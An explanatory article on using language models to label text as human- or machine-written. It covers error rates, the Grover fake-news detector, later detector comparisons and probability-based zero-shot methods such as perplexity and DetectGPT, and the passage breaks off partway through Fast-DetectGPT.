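# Using language models to label machine-written text

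## What a label says about a text, and who can supply it

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can sort text as well as write it. Researchers use them to label texts that language models wrote, marking each as human or machine, good or bad, or true or false. How far to trust these labels is disputed, because a language model may misjudge writing that resembles its own.

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 online reviews, knows nothing about who wrote them, and wants each one labeled human or machine. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, had 13.8 million reviews from the consumer site Trustpilot and no direct way to tell which ones a machine had written. Instead of labeling them, they looked for shifts in the ratings just after OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, cut its prices or released a new model. This method can detect a change across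 the whole pool of reviews but can't show whether a machine wrote a particular one.

A researcher can use labels to train a detector, meaning any system that outputs a human-or-machine label or a score for one. *A Survey of AI-generated Text Forensic Systems* (Kumarage, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes a class of detectors that learn from labelled texts. Labels can also be used to score an existing detector. Developers of new language models, who take most of their training text from the web, can use labels to filter out what older models wrote. Other people only want to know how common machine text is. To estimate this, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran detectors over 5.1 million web pages for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. The effect of wrong labels depends on the use. A statistician who knows how often the labels are wrong can correct an overall estimate, but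 a detector trained on them may learn the mistakes.

### What a language model does

A language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of an unfinished sentence about the water of Walden Pond, which is "so beautifully ...". The next word is likely to be "blue", "green" or "clear", but not "refrigerator".

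In the 2026 draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin show how such a program writes. The text so far is "So long and thanks for", and to keep the example small the model knows only four words. It gives "all" a probability of .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08. The program then draws a word at random in proportion to these numbers, so "all" comes up 44 times in 100. It adds the word to the text, computes new probabilities for the longer text and draws again, until it draws a marker for the end. (Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

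Developers often adjust the sampling to favour more likely words. The model produces a raw score for each word, and the word's probability is exp(score/T) divided by the sum of exp(score/T) over all words, where T is the temperature. At T = 1 the probabilities are those given above; at T = 0.5 "all" rises to .59 and "that" falls to .02. Generated text therefore tends to contain words that its own model rated as likely, and some detectors rely on this.

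The scores come from training. A developer has the model predict the next word throughout a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts the model to give the actual next word a higher probability. The developer then trains the model on instructions and suitable responses so that it follows requests. Finally, the developer trains it on pairs of replies, one marked as accepted and the other as rejected, usually by a person.

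Next-word prediction can also produce a label. Jurafsky and Martin give the model the words "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. With a review in place of the sentence and "human" and "machine" as the candidate words, the model will label the review's authorship, though the label may be wrong.

### Origin, quality and truth

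An origin label gives who or what wrote a text, a quality label gives a score or preference for how good it is, and a truth label gives whether its claims are true. None of these labels determines the others. For example, a shop owner pastes a kettle manufacturer's data sheet into a chatbot, asks for a review and gets "This kettle holds 1.7 litres, boils in about four minutes and switches itself off." The review is machine-written, its claims are true, and it is clear and to the point, so its quality label is perhaps four out of five. If a customer reviews the same kettle by typing "ketel is gr8, holds 3 litres!!", that review is human-written, poor and false.

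People confuse one kind of label with another. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2023) warns that users often mistake fluency and confidence for truthfulness, and so infer a truth label from a quality label. The word "fake" causes similar confusion with reviews. Most people would call the kettle review fake, even though it is accurate, because it doesn't come from a real customer. Trustpilot deals with this by marking a review as verified if it can link it to a confirmed transaction or experience. Whether or not a review is verified, either a person or a chatbot may have written it.

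Kumarage and colleagues define detection as a function that outputs 1 for a machine-written text and 0 for a human-written one. They distinguish this from attribution, which identifies the model, and from the study of the text's intended purpose. An origin label of 1 therefore does not show which model wrote the text or whether anyone meant harm.

When a person drafts a review and a model tidies it, the label of 1 or 0 depends on a rule that the researcher has to set beforehand. Visokay and colleagues count text that a model revised as AI-generated. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) instead uses a scale, with an edit ratio of 0 for human documents and 1 for generated ones, and its corpus includes edited versions of 1,000 human documents. If one labeller counts a tidied review as AI-generated and another counts it as human, they will disagree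 even if both know exactly how it was written.

### Records, readers and models

The model that wrote a text is its generator, and the model or person that assigns a label is the labeller. An origin label can also come from a record of how the text was produced, with no judgement of style, in which case it is a known-origin label. For example, someone who asks a model for 5,000 reviews and saves the output knows that the model wrote them.

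A text's date can also be good evidence that a person wrote it. *Sem-Detect* (2026), which presents a detector for scientific peer reviews, compares pre-2022 reviews from two machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, with reviews that models wrote or refined. Visokay and colleagues similarly use web pages from before 2022, assuming that machine text was rare then. Some did exist, because weaker generators were already available. A developer can also watermark a model's text by building in a pattern that software can find later. But as Kumarage and colleagues note, this requires the cooperation of whoever builds or hosts the model, and people who deploy one maliciously are unlikely to give it.

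No record exists for the 10,000 reviews, which is normal outside a laboratory. *Gen-Review* (2025) describes a collection of peer reviews that includes texts the researchers generated themselves, so they knew those were machine-written. When they ran a detector over reviews that people had submitted to ICLR, it flagged some of those too. Without a record, the researchers could not tell whether the flags were right, and they warned that the tool might lead to false accusations.

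A human reader has only the text to judge from. Readers already label the origin of texts without being asked. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) looks at Amazon customers who say in their reviews that they suspect a machine wrote the book. Some may recognise the style and others may be mistaken, and the study leaves open how many fall into each group. The ability to recognise machine-written text seems to vary between readers. People who write with language models every day can point to particular cues in a text, so others can at least examine their verdict.

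A model also has only the text to judge from. Developers can get a label by training the model on labelled examples, computing a score from the probabilities it assigns to the words of the text, or asking it in plain language. Bhattacharjee gave ChatGPT the prompt "Is the following generated by an AI or written by a human" and sorted the answers into human-written, AI-generated and unclear.

### Counting the mistakes

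A labeller that judges from the text alone will sometimes mistake human writing for machine writing, or machine writing for human. Suppose the researcher has ten reviews of known origin, five by people and five by a machine, and a detector scores each from 0 to 100 for how machine-like it is. Every review that scores 50 or more is labelled "machine".

| Score | Actual origin | Label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
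| 10 | human | human | correct |
| 20 | human | human | correct |
| 30 | human | human | correct |
| 40 | machine | human | false negative |
| 45 | human | human | correct |
| 48 | machine | human | false negative |
| 65 | machine | machine | correct |
| 70 | human | machine | false positive |
| 85 | machine | machine | correct |
| 95 | machine | machine | correct |

The false positive rate is the share of human texts labeled "machine", here one in five, or 20%. The false negative rate is the share of machine texts labeled "human", here two in five, or 40%. Each rate has its own denominator, so neither depends on the number of texts of the other kind. Raising the cut-off lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate. At 35, the detector catches every machine text but wrongly flags two human texts. At 75, it flags no human texts but misses three machine texts.

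AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the scores without fixing a cut-off. It is the chance that a random machine text scores as more machine-like than a random human text. The texts here form 25 pairs of one machine text and one human text. The machine text that scored 40 outscores three human texts, those at 48 and 65 outscore four each, and those at 85 and 95 outscore all five. The machine text therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ordering would give 1.

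A detector with a respectable AUROC can still produce poor labels. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 reviews are machine-written, and the rates from the small test hold at the cut-off of 50. The detector flags 600 of the 1,000 machine reviews and 1,800 of the 9,000 human ones, so people wrote three-quarters of the flagged reviews. A researcher who uses the share of flagged reviews to estimate how common machine text is will report 24%, when the true share is 10%.

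The estimate can be repaired if the error rates are right. The flagged share equals the true share times (1 − false negative rate), plus the human share times the false positive rate. Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate),

which here is (0.24 − 0.20) / 0.40, or 10%. Visokay and colleagues use a much more elaborate model with the same purpose, and let the error rates vary with such things as language and the length of the text. The repair works for the total only. It does not reveal which 1,800 people the detector has wrongly flagged, and it needs error rates from texts whose origin someone actually knows.

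### Why use a model at all

Price is the most obvious reason. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid crowdworkers about $0.083 a label to mark whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants, and about $0.001 a label to have GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, do the same job. At those rates, labeling the 10,000 reviews would cost $830 with crowdworkers or $10 with GPT-5.2. These figures are only a rough guide, because the study labeled short comments for hate speech. The cost also depends on the model. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports a cost per example of no more than about $0.0025 for a model run on the researcher's own hardware, but about $0.36 for GPT-5.2 Pro, which is close to what its crowdworkers cost.

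Models can also label text faster than people. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), three models accessed over the internet each labelled 64 transcripts in 10 to 30 minutes, compared with an estimated 69 hours by hand. A smaller model that the researchers ran themselves took about 38 hours.

A model can also give reasons for its label. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) asked people and language models to tell real product reviews from generated ones and compared how the two groups reasoned. A written reason gives the researcher something to check, unlike a bare score. But the model generates the reason word by word, like any other text, so the reason isn't guaranteed to describe what led to the label.

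The worry is that the labeller may share the generator's writing habits. The survey *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025) lists some that earlier studies report: a less varied vocabulary, more complex syntax, and more nominalisation, or turning verbs into nouns ("the assessment of the product" for "assessing the product"). A labeller trained in much the same way on similar web text may well write that way too. Models from different developers may also share habits. Visokay and colleagues point out that newer models are trained on web text partly generated by older ones, so habits can pass between them.

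It is hard to say in advance whether a labeller's resemblance to the generator will help or hurt. It should help if the labeller's own probabilities distinguish machine text from human text. If the labeller treats familiar prose as human, resemblance produces false negatives, and in quality labels it may appear as self-preference, where a model rates its own text above other text. These mistakes would also lean in one direction, so a second, similar model would add little. Visokay and colleagues met a version of this problem with two related detectors, the commercial Pangram 4 and its open counterpart. The detectors' errors were too closely correlated to count as independent readings, and the team kept Pangram 4 only as a check on error rates. The view that resemblance helps owes much to a 2019 study of machine-written fake news, in which the generator Grover was the best detector of its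 own articles.

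## Grover and the claim that the best detector is the generator

Grover is a language model that writes news articles. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence built it to study "neural fake news", their term for propaganda that a model writes in the style of a newspaper. Their 2019 paper, *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, reported that Grover detected its own articles with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best of the other detectors.

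### How the study worked

The study describes a game between two players. An adversary generates stories that have to look real, and a verifier classifies articles as human-written or machine-written. The verifier has unlimited real news but only a few of the adversary's articles. Online platforms are often in this position, because they can train on articles from accounts they have blocked but have few examples from new accounts.

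To simulate an adversary, the team trained Grover on 120 gigabytes of articles from 5,000 news sites. Given a website, a date, authors and a headline, Grover writes the body of the article one token at a time. It has the same architecture as GPT-2, a general-purpose OpenAI model from the same year, and comes in three sizes, with 124 million, 355 million and 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Crowdworkers gave articles from known propaganda sites an average trustworthiness score of 2.19 out of 3, and gave the largest Grover's rewrites of them 2.42.

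The team then turned Grover into a detector. As the model reads an article, it computes a long list of numbers at every position, which it normally uses to predict the next word. The team put a special marker at the end of each article, took the list of numbers at that point and fed it into one extra layer that outputs "human" or "machine". They then fine-tuned the model, which means they trained it further, in this case to match the labels on a set of articles. The generator had gone through 800,000 training steps, but the detector started from a copy saved after 700,000, so its starting parameters were not exactly the same as the generator's.

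The team based the labelled articles on news from April 2019, a month that Grover's training text did not cover. Grover wrote new bodies for 10,000 of these articles, and another 10,000 served as the human examples. The team split the 20,000 articles into 10,000 for training (5,000 per label), 2,000 for adjusting settings and 8,000 for testing. They trained several other detectors on the same articles, including GPT-2, BERT and FastText. BERT, a Google model, uses the words on both sides of each position, whereas Grover and GPT-2 use only the words before it. FastText, the simplest detector, works from counts of words and short phrases.

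In the unpaired test, a detector labels one article at a time. In the paired test, it gets a human article and a generated one with the same headline and other details, and must give the generated one the higher machine score. The paired test needs no cut-off, much like AUROC, and it gives higher figures. The largest Grover scored 98.8% on its own articles in this test. *Deepfake Text Detection* (2022) calls the paired test unrealistic because it assumes the verifier has the real article behind each generated one. Someone labelling a pile of texts has no such pairs, so the unpaired figures are the relevant ones here.

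### How much of the gap is size

The table gives the unpaired accuracy of each detector, in per cent, against each size of Grover. Guessing would give 50. The team tried six sampling settings for each combination and reported the one on which the detector was least accurate.

| Detector | Parameters | Grover 1.5B | Grover 355M | Grover 124M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | 1.5B | 91.6 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
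| Grover | 355M | 79.5 | 91.0 | 98.7 |
| GPT-2 | 355M | 70.1 | 77.2 | 88.0 |
| BERT | 340M | 68.0 | 78.9 | 93.7 |
| Grover | 124M | 71.3 | 79.4 | 90.0 |
| GPT-2 | 124M | 67.7 | 73.2 | 81.8 |
| BERT | 110M | 67.2 | 75.0 | 82.0 |
| FastText | 11M | 63.8 | 65.4 | 70.0 |

The 92% in the paper's abstract is the 91.6% in the top row, rounded. The 73% does not appear in the column for the 1.5B generator, where the best detector other than Grover is GPT-2, at 70.1%. That GPT-2 detector has less than a quarter as many parameters as the largest Grover, which beats it by 21.5 points. A Grover detector with 355 million parameters, the same size as GPT-2, scores 79.5%, which cuts the lead by more than half, to 9.4 points. At that size, Grover leads BERT by 11.5 points. Among the smallest versions, its lead is only about four points.

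Size also limits how accurate a related detector can be. The 124M Grover labels its own articles correctly 90% of the time but the 1.5B Grover's articles only 71.3% of the time, even though both models were trained on the same news.

Another weakness of the equal-size comparison is that Grover had trained on far more news than its rivals. Zellers and colleagues gave BERT some extra training on news, in 50,000 steps of 256 passages each. The largest Grover had trained for 700,000 steps of 512 passages before it became a detector, which is about 28 times as many passages. They describe no extra news training for GPT-2. Some of Grover's lead may therefore come from familiarity with news in general, and the experiment can't separate this from familiarity with its own writing.

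### Drift and the missing tail

Zellers and colleagues think Grover does well because generated text carries traces that a similar model can pick up. One trace is drift, which happens because a model is trained to predict the next word of human text but generates by continuing from its own words. If it draws an unlikely word, it continues from a passage unlike its training text, which makes another odd word more likely. Researchers call this exposure bias. To measure it, the team computed Grover's perplexity (how surprising a text is to the model) at each position in an article. When Grover sampled without excluding unlikely words, its articles had higher perplexity than human ones, and the difference grew as the articles went on.

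A developer can reduce drift by ruling out unlikely words. Grover mainly does this with nucleus sampling, or top-p. At each step, the program ranks the possible words by probability, keeps the smallest group from the top whose probabilities add up to at least p, and draws from that group. For example, the four-word model continued "So long and thanks for" with "all" (.44), "the" (.33), "your" (.15) or "that" (.08). With p = 0.9, the program keeps the first three words, which add up to .92, and never writes "that", although people will still write it 8 times in 100 if the model's probabilities are accurate.

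The unlikely words that the program removes are called the tail of the distribution, and their absence is a trace too. In a long text it becomes conspicuous. Suppose each word that a person writes has a chance p of falling inside the kept group. The chance that all n words of the text fall inside is then

p × p × ... × p = pⁿ.

Top-p sampling excludes the least likely words at each step. If each word of a human text has a 96% chance of falling within the cutoff at p = 0.96, the chance that all the words in a 300-word text do is 0.96³⁰⁰, or about 5 in a million. Text generated with this cutoff never contains a word beyond it. A detector that knew the exact cutoff at each step could therefore separate almost all human and machine texts of this length by checking for a single excluded word.

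The formula assumes that each word falls inside or outside the kept group independently of the others, and that the model's probabilities fit human writing. It also assumes the group holds exactly 96% of the probability, though it usually overshoots a little, as the .92 above does. If it held 98% at every step, a 300-word human text would stay inside about once in 430 times. That is much more often than 5 in a million, but still rare enough for the argument to work.

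The cut is hard to find because it depends on how the generator ranks the words. Suppose a different model gives "that" a probability of .15 and "your" .08. Its ranking implies that "your" should be the missing word, but the generated texts contain "your" and lack "that", so the gap is less clear. A detector that began as a copy of Grover ranks words almost exactly as Grover does. From this, Zellers and colleagues conclude that detecting machine-written news requires an inductive bias similar to the generator's, meaning a similar built-in tendency to learn some patterns from limited examples more readily than others.

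In the Grover paper's tests, detection was hardest when p was between about 0.94 and 0.98, as one would expect if free sampling causes drift and heavy cutting leaves an obvious gap. The hardest setting was considerably lower when the detector was BERT than when it was a Grover of similar size, so cutting off more of the tail didn't seem to help BERT much. This evidence fits the explanation but is indirect, and the paper says only that Grover "might" be the best detector for this reason.

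The paper also suggests, with little support from its results, that the traces may be most visible to a model that reads from left to right. GPT-2 reads from left to right and BERT doesn't, yet at about 350 million parameters GPT-2 beats BERT only on the largest generator's articles, by two points, and does worse than BERT on articles from the two smaller generators.

A detector unrelated to the generator can sometimes also detect that unlikely tokens were excluded during sampling. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on 250,000 passages from GPT-2 and 250,000 from the web for each of several sampling methods. When GPT-2 drew only from its 40 most likely tokens, BERT was right 88% of the time. This method makes common words so frequent that a detector using only word counts reached 79%. BERT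 scored 81% with nucleus sampling at p = 0.96, only slightly better than its 79% when GPT-2 sampled from all tokens. The 40-token limit therefore made the text easier for BERT to detect, but the finer cutoff of nucleus sampling, the kind Grover uses, helped it little. This is roughly what Zellers and colleagues would predict.

### Training on a smaller model's articles

A verifier may not have 5,000 articles from the adversary. To see how much this matters, Zellers and colleagues kept the number of machine-written training articles at 5,000 but took only some of them from the 1.5B Grover. The rest came from a smaller Grover, with a random cut-off for each article because a real verifier wouldn't know which cut-off the adversary used.

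When the detector was trained on 16 to 256 articles from the 1.5B model and the rest from the 355M model, its accuracy was around 78%. Trained on only the articles from the 1.5B model, it stayed around 50%, the same as guessing. Accuracy climbed to about 92% as the share of articles from the 1.5B model rose.

These figures show that the result depends heavily on the training examples. A detector built from the generator was no use with only a handful of them. Adding articles from a smaller model in the same family made up much of the difference, which helps a researcher who can run a small model but has no access to the large one.

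### Where Grover's labels came from

The team labeled every training article in the study by its known origin. They had generated the machine-written articles with Grover and taken the human-written ones from news sites. They trained Grover on these labels and measured how well it labeled new articles, but never used its labels as ground truth.

The study is therefore evidence that a generator can make a good classifier, but not that it can supply the labels. To follow Grover's method, the researcher with 10,000 reviews of unknown origin would first need several thousand reviews of known authorship. If that researcher instead asked a chatbot to label the reviews and trained a detector on its answers, the 92% figure couldn't be used to judge the detector.

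*Real or Fake?* (Bakhtin, Gross and colleagues, 2019) compared a generator used without labelled examples to classifiers trained on them. The passages were 160 tokens long, and a model had written only the first or last 20 or 40 tokens. Labelling passages using only the total probability that a generator assigned to them was right 57.1% of the time for fiction, 50.8% for news and 50.5% for Wikipedia. A classifier of the same size, trained on labelled passages, scored 91.7%, 88.4% and 76.4%. Even a much smaller classifier with an older design scored 84.7% on fiction. Total probability is a crude measure and the passages were hard, so these figures are a poor guide to the best accuracy that a generator's probabilities can give. In this comparison, though, most of the accuracy came from the labelled examples.

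The labels in the Grover study recorded only whether a person or a machine wrote each article, despite the word "fake" in the study's title. The detectors could not check an article's claims.

### RoBERTa against the generator

OpenAI soon ran a similar comparison on its own model, GPT-2. Its report on the model's release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), covers the risks of misuse and ways to detect the model's text. According to the survey *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (2020), OpenAI fine-tuned both GPT-2 itself and RoBERTa as detectors on GPT-2's output. RoBERTa is a Facebook model with the same basic design as BERT but much more training. It identified text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy and was more accurate than a GPT-2 detector of equal capacity, so in this case the generator was not the best detector of its own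 text.

RoBERTa detected Grover's articles about as well as a Grover of the same size did. *Neural Deepfake Detection with Factual Structure of Text* (2020) tested detectors with 355 million parameters on news from the 1.5B Grover. RoBERTa scored 80.7% and Grover 80.8% in the unpaired test, and 89.2% and 89.0% in the paired test. By contrast, Grover had earlier led BERT by more than 11 points. The paper's own detector, which combines RoBERTa with a representation of the facts in the article, was 4.2 points more accurate than RoBERTa in the unpaired test, so it also beat Grover at that size. The 1.5B Grover's 91.6% is still well above all of these scores, but RoBERTa's largest version has only 355 million parameters, so it can't be compared with a RoBERTa of equal size.

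Zellers and colleagues seem to have compared Grover with a fairly weak alternative. RoBERTa's training text is the more likely reason it did better than BERT, since it included a large collection of news and an open copy of the sort of web pages OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Processing text in both directions was probably not BERT's problem, because RoBERTa does that too. This would fit a weaker form of the hypothesis, in which a good detector must be trained on the kind of text the generator was trained on but needn't share its architecture or parameters.

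Bakhtin and colleagues also found that a detector based on RoBERTa outperformed a left-to-right one on news, 94.1% to 88.5%. But the RoBERTa detector was almost twice as large, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference was due to reading direction.

One result appears to favour the generator. Tan, Plummer and Saenko (2020) mainly studied news articles with pictures in *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News*, but they also rebuilt Grover's detector using BERT's internal representations of the text in place of Grover's. The rebuilt detector labelled only 56% of articles correctly, which they attribute to the loss of Grover's own representations. But they seem to have left BERT's representations unchanged and trained a small network on top, whereas Zellers and colleagues fine-tuned BERT itself and got 67.2% from the small version. The two studies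 also used different articles. The low accuracy probably reflects the way Tan and colleagues used BERT more than any special advantage of the generator.

The question mattered in practice in 2019, when researchers were arguing over whether to publish models that could write propaganda. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers wrote that Grover detects fake news well "precisely because" it is also good at generating it, and gave this as a reason for releasing the model. The RoBERTa results weaken that argument but don't refute it. If an unrelated model can detect the text equally well, defenders don't need the generator's parameters, though they still need examples of its writing. A developer could provide those by publishing samples or letting people use the model online.

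### Text from other generators

Tan and colleagues point out that someone labeling text from the web rarely knows which model wrote it. A detector that works on only one generator's text is of limited use for this task.

Zellers and colleagues report in a footnote that their detector, trained only on Grover's articles, identified news from the largest GPT-2 with 96% accuracy, compared with 91.6% for Grover's own articles. The footnote doesn't include the number of human articles the detector wrongly flagged in that test. *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* cites a 2020 study in which the published Grover detector did poorly on text from other generators. The detector may have done so well on GPT-2 because GPT-2 and Grover share an architecture and their largest versions are about the same size.

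Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, tested this kind of transfer more thoroughly. They trained a separate detector on the output of each of 13 generators. All the detectors started from ELECTRA, a model that wrote none of the texts. Their average accuracy on the generator they had trained on was between 94% and 96%, depending on the type of text. None worked on all 13 generators, but a detector trained on a medium-sized model usually worked on a larger version of the same model, just as articles from the smaller Grover had helped to catch the larger one. For Meta's LLaMA, the detector trained on the smaller version was slightly better at identifying the larger version's news than the detector trained on the larger version itself.

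Pu and colleagues also trained a detector on text from all the generators together. It was right about 88% of the time on news from GPT-4. When they left GPT-4 out of the training text but kept GPT-3, accuracy was still about 85%. When they left out both, it dropped to 43%, worse than guessing. For reviews, the corresponding drop was from 94% to 63%. A detector apparently doesn't need examples from the target model if it has examples from a closely related one.

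It is less clear which kind of relationship matters. In one experiment, Bakhtin and colleagues kept the training text the same and changed the generator's architecture. A detector then scored six or seven points lower than one trained on the right architecture. Changing the text lowered the score far more. A detector trained on fiction and machine imitations of it scored 63.5% on news, against 88.4% for one trained on news. The human passages changed along with the generated ones, so part of the drop reflects an unfamiliar genre. Even so, the result is consistent with the suggestion from the RoBERTa results that familiarity with the training text matters more than a shared architecture.

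A detector can also fail when the generator stays the same but the sampling method changes. Ippolito and colleagues trained BERT on text that GPT-2 had generated by sampling each token from the 40 most likely. BERT was 90% accurate on other text sampled this way, but 44% accurate on text that the same GPT-2 had sampled without that limit. Training BERT on nucleus-sampled text instead gave accuracy between 78% and 81%, whichever sampling method GPT-2 used.

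In more recent work, detectors vary widely in how well they transfer to new generators. *OpenTuringBench* (2025) tested 12 detectors on text from a model they had not been trained on. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged texts that are really machine-written with the share of machine texts caught, ranged from 0.68 to 0.999. *When Detection Fails* (2025) tested detectors on social media posts written by models fine-tuned for that purpose. The accuracy of GPTZero, a commercial detector, fell to the level of guessing, and the study found ready-made detectors generally unreliable for such text.

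### One detector for each model

If a generator is the best detector of its own text, the obvious approach is to build a collection of detectors, one from each generator. Gromadzki, Wróblewska and Kaliska (2026) did this in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text*. They collected text from 21 models, 20 of which they could run themselves, and trained each of those 20 to detect its own output. They expected these to be the most effective detectors because a model's parameters already incline it towards a particular style.

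The detectors' accuracy ranged from 77.8% for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, to 92.3% for Mistral-Nemo, from the French company Mistral AI. The researchers then combined the 20 detectors with one for GPT-4.1 nano, the OpenAI model whose parameters they didn't have. The combined system labelled a text as machine-written if any of the 21 detectors flagged it. Its accuracy was 71.3%, well below the 88% of a ready-made open detector on the same test texts.

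Most of the errors were false positives. The system caught 98.8% of machine texts, but its other figures imply that it also flagged about 61% of human ones. If each of the 21 detectors wrongly flagged just 4.4% of human texts, and their mistakes were independent, at least one would flag a given human text 61% of the time. Using one detector for each model family reduced the number of detectors to six and raised the accuracy to 80.6%. Training a single model on text from all the generators worked best. Phi-4, a larger Microsoft model, reached 99.6% this way, and the other 15 models trained on the mixture all scored at least 99.3%.

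The gap between 99.6% and 71.3% somewhat exaggerates the difference. Gromadzki and colleagues scored the single detectors token by token and the combined systems text by text. The self-detectors also had a harder task than Grover, which only had to separate its own articles from human ones. Half of each self-detector's training data was its own text, and the other half mixed human writing with text from all the other models, so Phi-4-mini had to tell its own output from that of five other Phi models. Gromadzki and colleagues also trained only the final layer of each model, whereas Zellers and colleagues had fine-tuned Grover itself.

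The study also allows a fairer comparison. The researchers trained 16 of the same models to pick out text from GPT-4.1 nano, using data built the same way, with half from the target and half from everything else. All 16 were better at finding GPT-4.1 nano's text than their own. Phi-4 scored 94.7% on GPT-4.1 nano and 88.8% on itself, and Phi-4-mini scored 92.3% and 77.8%. Being the generator clearly did not guarantee an advantage. But GPT-4.1 nano was the only OpenAI model in the collection, so its text may simply have been easier to single out. To find out whether a model has an advantage on its own text, the researchers would have to train the other models to find Mistral-Nemo's text, for example, and see whether any beat Mistral-Nemo's 92.3%.

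## Labels computed from word probabilities

The detectors that Gromadzki and colleagues built all needed training on labelled examples. A language model can also supply a label without that training, and without being asked a question. A program collects the probability that the model assigns to each word of the text, combines these into a score and applies a cut-off. Researchers call such detectors zero-shot because they aren't trained on labelled texts. The model that supplies the probabilities is called the scoring model, and it may or may not be the generator.

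### Perplexity

Suppose a scoring model reads two very short reviews. It gives the words of "It boils water quickly" probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.25, and the words of "It sulks before boiling" probabilities of 0.5, 0.02, 0.3 and 0.05. The perplexity of a text with n words is

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ))^(1/n).

For the first review, the product is 0.025 and its inverse is 40, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 40, or about 2.5. For the second, the product is 0.00015 and the perplexity is about 9.0. The model's average uncertainty at each word was about the same as in a choice among 2.5 equally likely words for the first review and nine for the second. With a cut-off of 5, the program labels the first "machine" and the second "human".

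Total probability shrinks as a text gets longer, so taking the nth root makes texts of different lengths comparable. In practice, programs get the same result using logarithms. The surprise of a word is −log p, and perplexity is exp(average surprise).

Choosing a good cut-off for a zero-shot detector still requires some texts of known origin, but far fewer than training a detector does.

*Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) tested how well perplexity separates machine-written answers to questions from human ones. People wrote half of the answers, and ChatGPT or Mistral-7B wrote the rest. The scoring models were three sizes of GPT-2 and two of GPT-Neo, an open model of similar design. The median perplexity of the machine answers was 24% to 45% of the median for the human answers. With the smallest GPT-2, the median was 11.4 for ChatGPT's answers and 44.3 for people's answers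 to the same questions. AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.93, and accuracy at the best cut-off ranged from 82% to 89%.

These are good results for such a simple measure, but both generators are several generations old. Baidya and colleagues also sampled Mistral's answers at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9, which both lower perplexity. Grover's freely sampled articles had higher perplexity than human ones, so a cut-off that works for one sampling method may fail for another.

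### Word rank

Whether a probability of 0.05 is high depends on the context. After "The kettle is", dozens of words would fit, so 0.05 may be among the highest probabilities. After "The United States of", a word with that probability would be a very odd choice. Rank, a word's place in the model's list of candidates, distinguishes the two cases. When the four-word model continued "So long and thanks for", "all" had rank 1 and "that" had rank 4.

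*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) describes a tool that colours each word by its rank among a language model's predictions. Words in the top 10 are green, those in the rest of the top 100 yellow, those in the rest of the top 1,000 red, and all others purple. Generated text is mostly green and yellow. Students judged texts correctly 54% of the time without the colours and 72% of the time with them.

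A classifier can also use the ranks to label text without a human reader. One that used only the share of words in each colour reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for one that used average probability. The test had only 50 articles from each of six sources, and the figure for average probability varied widely depending on which sources Gehrmann and colleagues held out. Later detectors mostly use the average of log(rank), which keeps a few very unusual words from dominating the score.

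Gehrmann and colleagues built GLTR on the assumption that generators overuse the words they rate as likely, which would give machine text low perplexity. Baidya and colleagues still later described the low perplexity of modern machine text as an "inversion" of what one would expect.

### Comparing a text with its alternatives

A text about an unusual subject contains unlikely words whoever wrote it, and using word ranks does not solve this problem. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) deals with it by comparing each text with slightly altered copies of itself, which have the same subject.

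DetectGPT blanks out two-word stretches until about 15% of the text is missing, and a second model, T5, fills the gaps. It does this about 100 times. The scoring model then computes the log-probability of the original and of every copy, and the score is

score = (log p(original) − average log p(copies)) / standard deviation of log p(copies).

Suppose a machine-written review has a log-probability of −100, and its altered copies average −112 with a standard deviation of 4. The score is the difference divided by the standard deviation, which is 3. A human review at −130 whose copies average −131, with the same standard deviation, scores 0.25, though its subject may be just as ordinary. The idea is that a generator's text is near a local peak of the probability the generator assigns, so most changes make the text less likely, while changes to human text can move the probability either way. Mitchell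 and colleagues call this difference probability curvature.

When the model that generated the text also scored it, DetectGPT averaged an AUROC of 0.97 on news, compared with 0.87 for log-rank and 0.83 for average log-probability. On stories, log-rank reached 0.96 and average log-probability 0.95, so DetectGPT had little room to improve on them.

DetectGPT is slow, and it is less accurate when the scoring model is not the model that wrote the text. In *Fast-DetectGPT*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used GPT-Neo to score text from ChatGPT. DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.82, while average log-probability reached 0.94 with the same scoring model.

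Fast-DetectGPT does away with the altered copies. At each position it keeps the preceding text fixed and compares the actual word with the other words the model could have produced there:

score = (log p(text) − μ) / σ,

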